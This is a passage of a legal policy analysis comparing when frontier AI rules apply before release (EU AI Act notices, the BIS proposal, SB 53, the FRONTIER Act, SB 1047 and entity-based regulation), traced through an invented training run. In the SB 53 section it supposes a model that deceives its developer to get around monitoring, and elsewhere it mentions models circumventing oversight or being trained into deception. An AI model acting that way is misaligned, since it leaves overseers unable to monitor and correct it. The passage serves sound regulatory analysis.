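The European version is in force. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this condition once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the condition is met or "it becomes known that it will be met".

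Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a provider should estimate the total compute before it starts the main pre-training run. If the estimate meets the threshold, the provider should notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate falls short, the provider should track actual and expected compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if the forecast changes. A provider therefore cannot rely on a low initial plan once it has decided to exceed it.

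Article 52 refers to what is "known", but the Commission says in its guidelines that a provider may have to give notice once it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet the condition. A developer that thinks it has a 60% chance of passing 10^25 FLOP does not know that it will, but could still have to give notice under the guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point.

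The words "will be met" in Article 52 must have some effect, and recital 112 makes it fairly clear that the legislators expected some notices before training was over. A reluctant developer could also rely on the rest of the article's wording, though, because it refers to a model that "meets" the condition and requires information showing that the requirement "has been met", and neither phrase fits a model that does not exist yet.

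The Act's heavier duties, which are to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and protect the model from theft, apply only once the model meets the condition, even if the provider gives notice earlier. The provider can use the notice to argue that its model will not be among the most advanced, but before training it can offer only forecasts, such as benchmark scores extrapolated from smaller models. Planned safeguards do not count, because the European Commission regards them as ways of managing a risk that the model still presents. Contesting the classification does not suspend any duties. According to answers on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the provider may send new evidence after the notice, so it could make its argument in January and support it with test results in the summer.

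If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the provider. The duties then apply retroactively from the date the model met the condition.

Companies that modify someone else's model may also have to give early notice. The guidelines generally treat such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the invented model, which used 1.3 x 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is about 4.3 x 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP, which is 13 times lower. A developer that keeps its compute secret therefore makes it more likely that its customers will have to notify the Commission.

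### Research before a model reaches the market

The Act's exemptions are hard to reconcile with this early notice. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market. Article 3 defines a provider as someone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. It also excludes prototypes from the definition of a general-purpose model. In January, the hypothetical developer therefore has no model, is not yet a provider, and is doing only work that Article 2(8) appears to exempt.

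The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* says that the exemption generally applies, but that certain duties "explicitly or implicitly pertain to the development phase" of models intended for the market. Its examples include the Article 52 duty to give notice and the Article 55 duty to assess risks that may stem from a model's development.

The alternative is a narrower reading, in which Article 52 applies only after a model has reached the market. By then the developer has usually used most of the training compute, so the phrase "will be met" would matter only for models that cross the threshold through further training after release. Such models exist, so the phrase would still have a use. But the Commission's reading is better, because recital 112 is about the planning that comes before a training run. Lexis+, a legal information service, still lists the Act's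 relevance during development as a source of uncertainty for companies.

Under the Commission's solution, the duty applies only if the developer expects to exceed the compute threshold and also intends to offer the model in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market". This is the closest the Act comes to a trigger based on planned deployment.

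A developer that has not decided whether to release its model in the EU could argue in good faith that it owes no notice. If it does release the model there, the Commission could ask for its earlier launch plans and customer contracts, and might conclude that the developer had always intended to do so. A large company that sells all its other models in the EU would struggle to claim that it had been undecided. But if the developer never offers the model in the EU, the Commission would probably have no case.

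Article 2(6) of the Act separately exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university could plan such a model well above 10^25 FLOP without having to give notice. A company that hoped to sell its research model later could not rely on this exemption. The BIS proposal had no equivalent, so an American university would have had to report plans for a research model above 10^26 FLOP.

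### Recital 97 and purely internal use

A company may also plan to train a model only for its own staff. Recital 97 covers providers that build their own model into their own AI system. According to the Commission's questions and answers, such a provider has placed the model on the market once it offers the system or puts it into service, unless three conditions are met: the company uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, the use does not affect anyone's rights, and the model does not present systemic risk. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would normally fail the last condition, so its developer could not use the exception.

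The guidelines, published later, are narrower. Their list of examples includes internal use only if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. According to the Service Desk answers, internal use counts "at least" in those cases, which leaves open whether it always counts for a model with systemic risk.

On the broader reading, a developer that plans an internal model in January should notify the Commission as soon as it knows the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. On the narrower reading, it must first predict how its staff will use the model in July, because using it to run a service for European customers would probably count, but using it to summarise meetings would not.

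A court might well reject the broader reading. A recital helps to interpret a law but cannot create a duty that the articles lack. Article 3 defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that lets its own engineers use a model is not obviously supplying it to anyone. The use must also have some connection to the Union, so purely internal research in California would probably fall outside the Act on either reading.

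### Amendments and enforcement up to late 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation published on 24 July and in force from 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Omnibus did not change the early notice rule in Article 52, where the European Commission's consolidated text marks no amendments from it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act still applies to those "placing on the market general-purpose AI models", so the question about the development phase also remains. The Omnibus did expand the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

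The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission began enforcing it with fines only on 2 August 2026. Even in the first year, the Commission was less patient about notices than about the more complex duties. In its answers, the Service Desk calls notification straightforward and expects providers to send notices "without any further delay". The AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office expects to continue and intensify these discussions after August 2026, and to use its formal powers when they are not enough.

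Some recent releases may not require notice yet. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models placed on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act. The Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if their names differ. A product released in late 2026 could therefore still benefit from the transition period if it came from the same run as a model placed on the market before August 2025, and outsiders may lack the technical details to tell.

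The number of notices is likely to grow. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold in the coming months. The article also reported that the Commission had not committed to raising the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged an update. Early notices are useful only if the agency has time to read them, and an agency that receives dozens about fairly ordinary models may pay less attention to the few about the most advanced ones.

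### The first notice for the invented run

The table gives the date of the first notice for the invented run, in which the developer plans 8 x 10^25 FLOP in January and raises the total to 1.3 x 10^26 in May. It assumes that the developer is an American company that intends from the start to release the model in the EU, and that both regimes are in force.

| Regime and reading | Event that leads to the notice | Latest date for the notice | Compute used by the end of that day (FLOP) |
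|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, developer knows when it approves the plan | Approval on 10 January | 24 January | 0 |
| AI Act, developer makes its estimate the day before training | Estimate on 28 February | 14 March | 1.4 x 10^25 |
| AI Act, if only the actual crossing counted | Crossing of 10^25 on 10 March | 24 March | 2.4 x 10^25 |
| BIS proposal, training stages added together | New plan on 10 May | 15 July | 1.25 x 10^26 |
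| BIS proposal, training stages counted separately | None | None | Not applicable |

The date of 24 January fits the Commission's guidelines best, because a developer that approves a plan for eight times the threshold can hardly deny knowing that the model will pass it. The Commission would then learn of the model 36 days before training began. A developer that put off its estimate until the last day could try to defend giving notice in mid-March, after the model had passed the threshold. But Article 52 requires notice "without delay", with two weeks only as the outer limit.

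BIS would apparently have received its first notice on 15 July, when the developer had used about 96% of the training compute and had five days left. If BIS sent its questions the same day, the answers would be due on 14 August, almost three weeks after staff began using the model. The developer's cluster would not have led to an earlier report, because it delivers about 1.2 x 10^19 operations per second, roughly a ninth of the BIS threshold.

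This delay came partly from the higher threshold, which the January plan did not reach, so it does not show that triggers based on plans fail in general. With a threshold of 10^25, BIS would have received notice on 15 January, nine days before the European deadline. If the developer had planned the full 1.3 x 10^26 from the start, BIS would also have received notice on 15 January, 45 days before training.

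The rest of the delay came from the quarterly schedule. If BIS had copied the European two-week deadline and kept its own threshold, the decision of 10 May would have required a notice by 24 May, 27 days before the total crossed 10^26. A quarterly schedule is convenient for companies that always have something to report, but it works badly when a company changes its plans during a run. A future rule could keep the quarterly updates and add a two-week deadline for new or enlarged plans.

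### Sharing information before and during training

A notice under Article 52 can be very short, because the Commission asks mainly for a compute figure and the method behind it. It expects to learn the rest through discussions with providers. According to the Commission's questions and answers, the AI Office expects these discussions to start early in development for models with systemic risk. The Service Desk encourages "close informal cooperation" during training and says that early contact should help companies comply and reach the market on time.

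Informal cooperation is flexible, and a developer may be more candid in a technical meeting than in a document revised by its lawyers. But such cooperation depends on the developer's goodwill, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much the AI Office has learned. Article 52 also sets no date for a second report, and in the hypothetical run, more than eight months pass between the January notice and the general release in October.

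The BIS proposal would have been more formal. Companies would have had to answer every question by a deadline and report again each quarter while the activity continued. BIS could also have asked about other safety and national-security matters, so the questions could have changed as it learned more. For a five-month training run fully planned from the start, BIS would have received one notice before the run and two more during it.

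More recent American policy has focused on finished models. GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models* reports on an order that gives the government an early look at powerful new models for up to 30 days. A preview lets officials examine the model itself, but it gives them much less time to prepare than a notice before training would.

Early reporting rules have to allow for honest mistakes. A developer may expect a model to be unremarkable, then find halfway through training that it is exceptionally good at breaking into computer networks. If regulators treat the original forecast as a false statement, developers will soon forecast as little as possible. The Commission partly allows for such mistakes. When it decides whether to exclude a model from the systemic-risk category, it can consider uncertainty in the provider's information and set conditions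 for reassessment. If it accepts the provider's arguments and the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify it again. The BIS proposal had a 14-day procedure for incomplete answers but none specifically for forecasts that turned out to be wrong, so a company could apparently have waited until the next quarterly notice to correct one.

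## The case for rules that apply when training starts or a model is first used internally

A law can apply before release without relying on guesses about a developer's plans if its trigger is an event inside the company. The usual candidates are the start of training and the first time the developer's own staff use the model for real work. Both leave records that let an investigator date them fairly well even a year later. The cluster's software logs when a training job starts and how many chips it uses. Staff need permission to use a model, and the servers that run it keep usage logs.

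Outsiders do not see training start or a model's first internal use as it happens, though, so a regulator depends on the developer to report it. A compute threshold that applies from the start of training also requires a forecast of the run's total compute, and American drafters have handled this in different ways.

### "Trained, or initiated the training of"

Under SB 53, a developer can be covered once it starts training a model, based on the computing power it intends to use. According to *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model. The person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold of 10^26 operations.

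The word "initiated" excludes training runs that are only planned. A company that approves a training run in January and starts it in March is not a frontier developer in February, however large the run will be. Once training has started, the words "intends to use" allow the run to be judged by its intended size, because the first day's logs cannot show how large it will become.

The act needs those words because of how it defines a frontier model. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Because the verb is in the past tense, a run that has used a tenth of that amount has not yet produced a frontier model. Taken alone, "initiated the training of a frontier model" would therefore apply to a developer only after the total passed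 10^26, months after the training began. A court would almost certainly accept that an unfinished model can count, because "intends to use" would otherwise have no purpose.

Coverage that rests on an intention can also lapse. The hypothetical developer from the first section becomes a frontier developer on 10 May, when it decides to add reinforcement learning. If it dropped that stage on 25 May, it would have used less computing power than the threshold and would no longer intend to exceed it. SB 53 would then no longer cover the developer, unless it had another large model.

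A harder problem is that the act's duties mostly concern frontier models, and the definition of a frontier model does not include the words "intends to". Suppose that on 5 June, with the total at 8.5 x 10^25, the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 53 requires a report if a "frontier model" does this. The company is already a frontier developer, but on a strict reading it does not have a frontier model until 20 June, so it could argue that it owes no report. A court might well reject that argument, since the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a model's development. But the drafters could have prevented it by putting "intends to" in the definition of the model as well.

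SB 53 also does not require a developer to tell anyone that training has begun. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that California has no registration scheme for identifying covered developers. The hypothetical developer would come under the act in May, and the state might not know for months.

### What the FRONTIER Act leaves out

The federal bill in the U.S. House of Representatives keeps part of California's definition of a frontier developer, covering an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" with the required compute. It omits the words "intends to use". The bill also narrows "foundation model" to a model "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". It defines a frontier model as a foundation model that "was trained" above the compute threshold, so a frontier model must also meet the commerce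 condition.

This leaves it unclear whether the bill covers an unfinished, unreleased model. On a strict reading, a model does not count as a frontier model until it has been trained with more than 10^26 operations and has been used or offered in commerce. The drafters borrowed most of California's wording but left out the words that cover unfinished models. Courts often treat such a change as deliberate, which supports the strict reading.

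The broader reading starts from the principle that every word in a statute should have some effect. If only finished models counted, anyone who had initiated the training of a frontier model would also have trained one, so the reference to initiating would add nothing. The bill's suspension power also supports this reading. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the "development" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would be of little use during training if a model became a frontier model only once it was trained and in use.

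The argument from "initiated" is weaker than it first appears. On the strict reading, "initiated" and "development" would still have some effect, though only in rather unusual cases. "Initiated" would cover a developer whose run has passed 10^26 and is still going, if someone is already using an early version. It would also cover a company that starts a run and sells the project before the run ends. "Development" could mean further training of a model already in use.

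The reference to commerce may be there mainly to show that Congress has the power to pass the bill, rather than to set when coverage begins. Congress would rely on its power over interstate commerce, and drafters routinely add such wording to bills that do. The summary from Trahan's office leaves the phrase out of its definition of a frontier model. If the phrase only marks the limits of federal power, then under a third possible reading, coverage begins when the total passes 10^26, whether or not anyone has used the model.

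The drafters may also have left out "or intends to use" by accident. The bill numbers its definitions but cites them by letter, so that "subsection (l)" apparently means paragraph 12, and it may contain other drafting errors. Restoring the missing words would settle most of the dispute. Without them, even the broad reading is incomplete, because a court must still decide what makes a run below the threshold count as training a frontier model. The court could consider the developer's intention, as if the missing words were there. Otherwise, the hypothetical developer would not know until June that it had been training a frontier model since March.

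### Dates for the invented run

The table shows when each text would first cover the hypothetical developer, assuming this is its first frontier model. A company that has already trained and released a frontier model is a frontier developer under both texts.

| Text and reading | Event that brings the developer under the text | Date |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, if the developer had planned 1.3 x 10^26 FLOP from the start | Training starts | 1 March |
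| SB 53, on the developer's actual plans | Decision to add reinforcement learning | 10 May |
| FRONTIER Act, if an intended frontier model counts | Decision to add reinforcement learning | 10 May |
| FRONTIER Act, if the commerce wording only marks federal power | Total passes 10^26 | 20 June |
| FRONTIER Act, strict reading, if a company's own use is use in commerce | Internal use starts | 25 July |
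| FRONTIER Act, strict reading, if it is not | Selected partners get access | 1 September |

The last two rows give readings of the federal bill that are 114 days apart because they differ on whether a company uses a model "in commerce" when its own engineers use it. Kwon and Casper think similar wording in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would arguably cover a system built to automate a company's internal research, if that research counts as use in commerce. The case for covering internal use is stronger under the FRONTIER Act, which requires reports on risk from internal use and so plainly treats such use as a federal concern.

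New York has moved towards the earlier trigger in deciding which developers its RAISE Act covers. As the legislature first passed it, the act applied to a developer that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended act covers those who "have trained or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The same amendments removed a developer's own use from the definition of "deploy", so the main publication duty now applies later.

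### SB 1047's duties before training

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024), which was vetoed, would have required developers to take several safety measures before they began training a model. A developer would have had to be able to shut the model down, protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and write a safety and security protocol. It would also have had to put senior staff in charge of the protocol, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the Attorney General.

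The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also had to describe the conditions for a shutdown and address the possibility of someone using the model to create another dangerous model. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer with enough compute to train a covered model intended to do so.

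These duties worked like a condition on release, except that the condition applied to training. No official had to approve the protocol.

The bill defined a covered model as one "trained using" more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, which raised the same problem with tense as SB 53. A duty that must be met before training has to depend on a forecast, but the bill never mentioned an intention to use that much compute. The cost test was close to an explicit forecast, because it used cloud prices at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer".

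In the invented run, the developer expects in March to stay below the threshold, so it has no reason to write a protocol. In June the total passes 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047 did not expressly require adding the training stages together, but if a court did so, the developer would have begun training a covered model without a protocol. The bill's list of duties contained no rule for a run that exceeded its planned compute. The cost test might have exempted the developer. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, the whole run would cost about $91 million, too little for either SB 1047 or New York's original act to cover it.

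SB 1047 was also fairly lenient toward developers that had no protocol. Its main penalty, up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation, applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. In other cases, the Attorney General could ask a court to order the developer to comply.

### The ban on developing without a filed statement

The FRONTIER Act appears to set a stricter rule. A large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file with the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Because development comes before deployment and operation, the bill appears to prohibit training without such a statement.

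The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three points of contact, but nothing about models, compute or safety. The company must pay a fee and renew the statement each year. The penalty is $10,000 for each day of noncompliance, a hundredth of the maximum for other breaches of the bill's reporting rules.

The ban also starts late for newcomers. It applies from one year after enactment or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Suppose the invented developer is large enough and the first year has passed. If it qualified on 10 May, the ban would apply from 8 August, 19 days after training ended. If it qualified only when partners got access on 1 September, the ban would apply from 30 November, two months after the general release. Either way, the developer would not have had to register before or during the training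 run. The ban therefore affects training mainly at companies that already have a frontier model and are working on the next one.

A register is useful beyond the information it contains because it tells officials which developers to question. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem with models that never leave the company. A regulator needs facts about compute and use to establish that a law applies, but often cannot demand those facts until it has done so. The Department of Energy would face this problem under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because it could request material only from developers it knew about. A duty to register requires the company to act first. New York has a similar duty, with renewal every two years, but Kwon and Casper note that its register identifies developers without revealing which models they use internally.

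### Arguments for a trigger at first internal use

A model first affects things outside its own training and testing when someone uses it for work, and the first users are usually the developer's staff. Kwon and Casper argue that this stage deserves attention because companies often run models internally with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with any request. Unlike a customer's chatbot, an internal model may be able to change the company's code or launch training runs.

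They also argue that outsiders get less information about internal models. When a company sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers probe it and competitors study it, whatever the company chooses to publish. None of this happens with an internal model. As a comparison, they cite drug regulation, where companies submit trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, long before a product reaches patients.

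Months can pass between a model's first internal use and its release. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes, citing GPT-4's system card, that OpenAI had the model available internally for six months before releasing it. A rule triggered by first internal use would have applied that much earlier than one triggered by release. It would also be harder to avoid, because a developer would have to leave the model unused, and an unused model is worth very little.

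An early trigger can, however, burden ordinary research. Engineers constantly try out new models, and requiring a formal assessment before each trial would slow them down and might discourage useful experiments. Detailed reports on internal models would also contain some of a company's most valuable secrets. These are good reasons to keep the requirements light at first use and the reports confidential, but weaker reasons to have no early trigger, since developers already assess the risks of the models they sell and could often apply the same methods a few months earlier.

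SB 1047 would have created such a trigger, though its drafters took time to settle the wording. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes a June version that required an assessment before "using" a covered model but prohibited only commercial or public use of dangerous models. In July the law firm Foley (2024) observed that the bill did not mention private use, which left its effect on companies' in-house models unclear.

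The final text, which the legislature passed in August, removed most of the doubt. A developer had to test whether a covered model could cause critical harm, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, before using it for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model or to legal compliance. It could not use the model for such purposes if the risk was unreasonable. It also had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of the first such use. If SB 1047 had covered the invented run, the assessment would have been due before 25 July and the statement by 24 August, eight days before partners got access.

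### Periodic summaries of internal risk

SB 53 relies on the summaries that large frontier developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, rather than on a check when a model is first used internally. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their assessments of internal models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments replaced this requirement with confidential summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law and open only to officials with a specific need to see them.

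Summaries are due on a regular schedule, so a new model can be in use for weeks before the state learns of it. If the hypothetical developer is large enough and reports at the end of each quarter, the first summary covering its new model is due on 30 September. By then, staff will have used the model for 67 days, and general release will be one day away.

SB 53 also requires a summary of "any" assessment of risk from internal use, so a company that made no assessment in a given quarter might claim it had nothing to summarise. This excuse has limits, because the company must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and manages internal risk, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. But the company decides how often the framework requires an assessment.

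The FRONTIER Act is stricter on several of these points. It requires "a summary of an assessment" every three months, which seems to imply the developer has made one. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the Under Secretary's agreement, whereas in California it only has to choose a reasonable schedule and communicate it in writing. The Under Secretary would also have to review each report. The committee's analysis of SB 53 mentions a duty to review incident reports but not the summaries.

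Companies write the summaries themselves, and Kwon and Casper object that neither California nor New York requires the underlying test data or has an independent way to check what companies write. The federal bill would add outside verifiers for the very largest developers. These verifiers would have access to unredacted records and report at least every six months, and their work would expressly cover internal use. This would answer much of the objection but cost considerably more.

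Periodic reports have one advantage over a trigger that applies only once, because companies keep changing the models they use internally. They train them further on their own code, connect them to new tools and make separate versions for different teams. An assessment from the first day of use may be badly out of date after two months of such changes, and a quarterly report at least gives the company a regular occasion to reassess the model.

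### Separating use from testing

Any rule triggered by internal use must define when use begins, which is hard because developers test a model by giving it real tasks, and some of the results are worth keeping. If 30 engineers spend a week trying out a new model and it fixes 200 genuine bugs, the company has both tested the model and used it.

The move from training to internal use can be gradual, as Anthropic's account of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, quoted by Pistillo, shows. During late-stage training, the company deployed several snapshots (copies of the model at particular points in training) for "provisional internal use and evaluation", and more staff adopted them over time. Real runs may therefore be less clear-cut than the invented one, in which internal use starts five days after training ends.

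Snapshots also complicate the compute threshold. If the invented developer's staff began using a copy saved on 10 June, that copy would have been trained with only 9 x 10^25 FLOP. It would not count as a frontier model by itself, however much they used it, even though a later version would cross the threshold ten days afterwards. A law could close this gap by treating every snapshot from a run intended to pass the threshold as part of the finished model.

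The American texts differ in how much internal use triggers their rules. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they review risks before deciding to use a model "extensively" internally. Kwon and Casper criticise both for not defining the word, which could refer to the number of staff using the model, how long they use it, its connections to other systems or how far the company relies on its work. Companies can define it themselves in their frameworks, and will presumably choose a definition that suits them. The FRONTIER Act omits the word and requires a framework to cover any decision about whether to use a model internally.

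SB 1047's test was the clearest, because using the model for a single purpose other than training or evaluating it was enough to trigger the rules. A developer could have the model grade its own practice answers, which counts as training, but having it write code for its successor would trigger the rules because the exception covered only "the covered model". Writing that code is one of the internal uses that most concern advocates of earlier rules. The drawback is that the trigger could also apply when one engineer asked the model to tidy up a spreadsheet. A small allowance for incidental use would have fixed this at little risk.

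European law already has a first-use trigger for AI systems, meaning models combined with the software and tools that people need to use them. The AI Act applies to providers that put a system "into service", which includes supplying it for their own use in the Union. Pistillo calls it an open question but argues that this could cover an internal system that a developer makes available to staff in a European office, while research and testing before that point would arguably remain exempt. The trigger covers systems, not models alone, so the duties for general-purpose models depend on the disputed interpretation of recital 97.

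Kwon and Casper set out two ways to define internal use more precisely. A functional test would apply if the company relies on the model's work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. These criteria are close to what a regulator cares about, but only the company can readily tell whether they are met. A mechanical test would apply once the model's total inference compute, the operations it performs when it runs, passed a set figure. That is easier to check and harder to manipulate, but it may not track danger very well, since a model could do serious damage within a few hours.

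Suppose a law set the limit at 10^24 FLOP and the invented developer gave a twentieth of its cluster to internal use from 25 July. The model would use 5 x 10^22 FLOP a day and reach the limit on 13 August, after 20 days. The law would also have to define which operations count. Reinforcement learning also involves running the model, so if those runs counted, the developer could pass the limit in June, before any of its staff had used the model. If the law excluded training and testing, the developer would have to sort its computing jobs by purpose, and the regulator would again depend on the developer's description of what its staff were doing.

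## The case for covering the developer instead of the system

A law triggered by training, internal use or release has to define each of those events, and developers can dispute every definition. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose avoiding many of these disputes by having frontier AI law cover the few large companies that develop the most advanced AI, rather than particular models or uses. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale.

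Supporters of covering the developer object mainly that compute thresholds miss capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the much smaller o1-mini. The small model could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. Such models also do better when they get more computing power to answer a question, which a count of training compute does not measure. A trigger based on the developer would cover o1-mini because OpenAI made it.

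Counting training compute is also getting harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, to repeat work after a crash, or to update a model that keeps learning from its users. Each question has several reasonable answers, so two states with the same threshold could cover different models. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would avoid this problem, but a developer could then stay outside the law by not looking for those capabilities.

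Some risks do not come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its security systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, generally stays the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product.

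They are also wary of rules based on use, because a customer can rarely tell that training has made a model deceptive and such rules affect far more people. On their reading, a Texas bill, HB 1709, could have required an employer to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, since an algorithm would decide who saw the ad.

### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, "or plans to spend" more than that in the current one. The research must aim, expressly or foreseeably, at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people or better. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the clause only as an illustration and say a legislature could change the amount or count only spending on compute.

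The clause combines a completed trigger with a planned one, and the planned trigger matters most for a new company. Without it, a developer that spent its first billion in 2027 would not come under the law until January 2028, when it might already have finished its first large model. The clause does not define "plans", and neither did the BIS proposal, but an annual budget is easier to identify than a plan for a particular model because a company normally approves a single written budget. A start-up whose budget depends on money it has not yet raised could still argue that it has no plan.

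Ball defended the choice of research spending on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025. American companies can deduct this spending from their taxes, so they already track it. Ball agreed with Wiblin, the podcast's host, that companies are more inclined to overstate it than to understate it. That inclination may weaken once a higher figure also brings regulation. The deduction also doesn't show how much of the money went into general-purpose AI rather than, say, advertising software. A company that spends $1.1 billion on frontier models might use this ambiguity to avoid regulation, though one that spends $10 billion could not.

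*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some counting rules would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work, such as abandoned branches of development. A spending threshold therefore needs accounting rules. The FRONTIER Act supplies some by counting costs paid or incurred for AI development, training, security and evaluation, whether the company records them as an immediate expense or spreads them over several years.

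### Duties that do not wait for a release

A large enough company would have ongoing duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest it could report at regular intervals on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or deploying, and on how it tested for them. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or to add substantially to the risk of severe harm, and it could not avoid this duty by calling a new model an update.

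If a rule covered the developer and required regular reports, it would matter much less whether the Project Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos Preview mainly to test it. Anthropic would have had to cover the model in its next report either way. A regulator would also not need to decide when a week of trials by the company's engineers became internal use.

Ball gave another reason in *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay in which he disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI. Models may start to learn continuously, with parameters that change every day or differ for each user. A law that applies once a finished model is released would then have no clear event to trigger it.

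Some dates would still matter. A company would have to know when the law first applies to it, and someone would have to identify when it made a major decision that it must disclose. If staff adopted a new model gradually, the company might never make a formal decision, and a six-monthly report could reach the government almost half a year after staff began using the model.

### Three tests of size

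The main American proposals all keep the compute threshold. SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal each combine it with a financial test. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such hybrids a sensible intermediate step, though they think hybrids keep some of the drawbacks of a model-based trigger.

SB 53 uses a revenue threshold. According to analyses for the California State Assembly, legislators first set it at $100 million to spare smaller start-ups, then raised it to $500 million in response to opposition. The threshold applies to revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer's status changes only on 1 January. Most of the act's requirements apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

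Revenue from any source counts toward SB 53's $500 million threshold. *More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter article, notes that about 9,100 American companies had sales above that amount in 2024. Any of them would become a large frontier developer as soon as it trained its own frontier model. The article predicts that nearly all of them will license a model instead, so this is a minor problem for now.

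To be a large frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The test is repeated on the first day of each month. The revenue threshold averages less than $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's. A higher tier, with independent verification, starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

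The bill gives newcomers time to prepare. A company has until 90 days after it first qualifies as large, or a year after enactment if that is later, to register, publish a safety framework and hire a compliance auditor. A company that reaches the higher tier generally has another 90 days to retain a licensed verifier. SB 53 gives some advance warning, because a company whose sales pass $500 million in September can see that its status will change in January.

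Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers of models that need more than 10^25 FLOP if they either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It does not say whether a year means a calendar year or any 12 months. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic later circulated a draft bill in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) attributes these thresholds to the framework, so the draft bill may use different ones.

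### A company with no product

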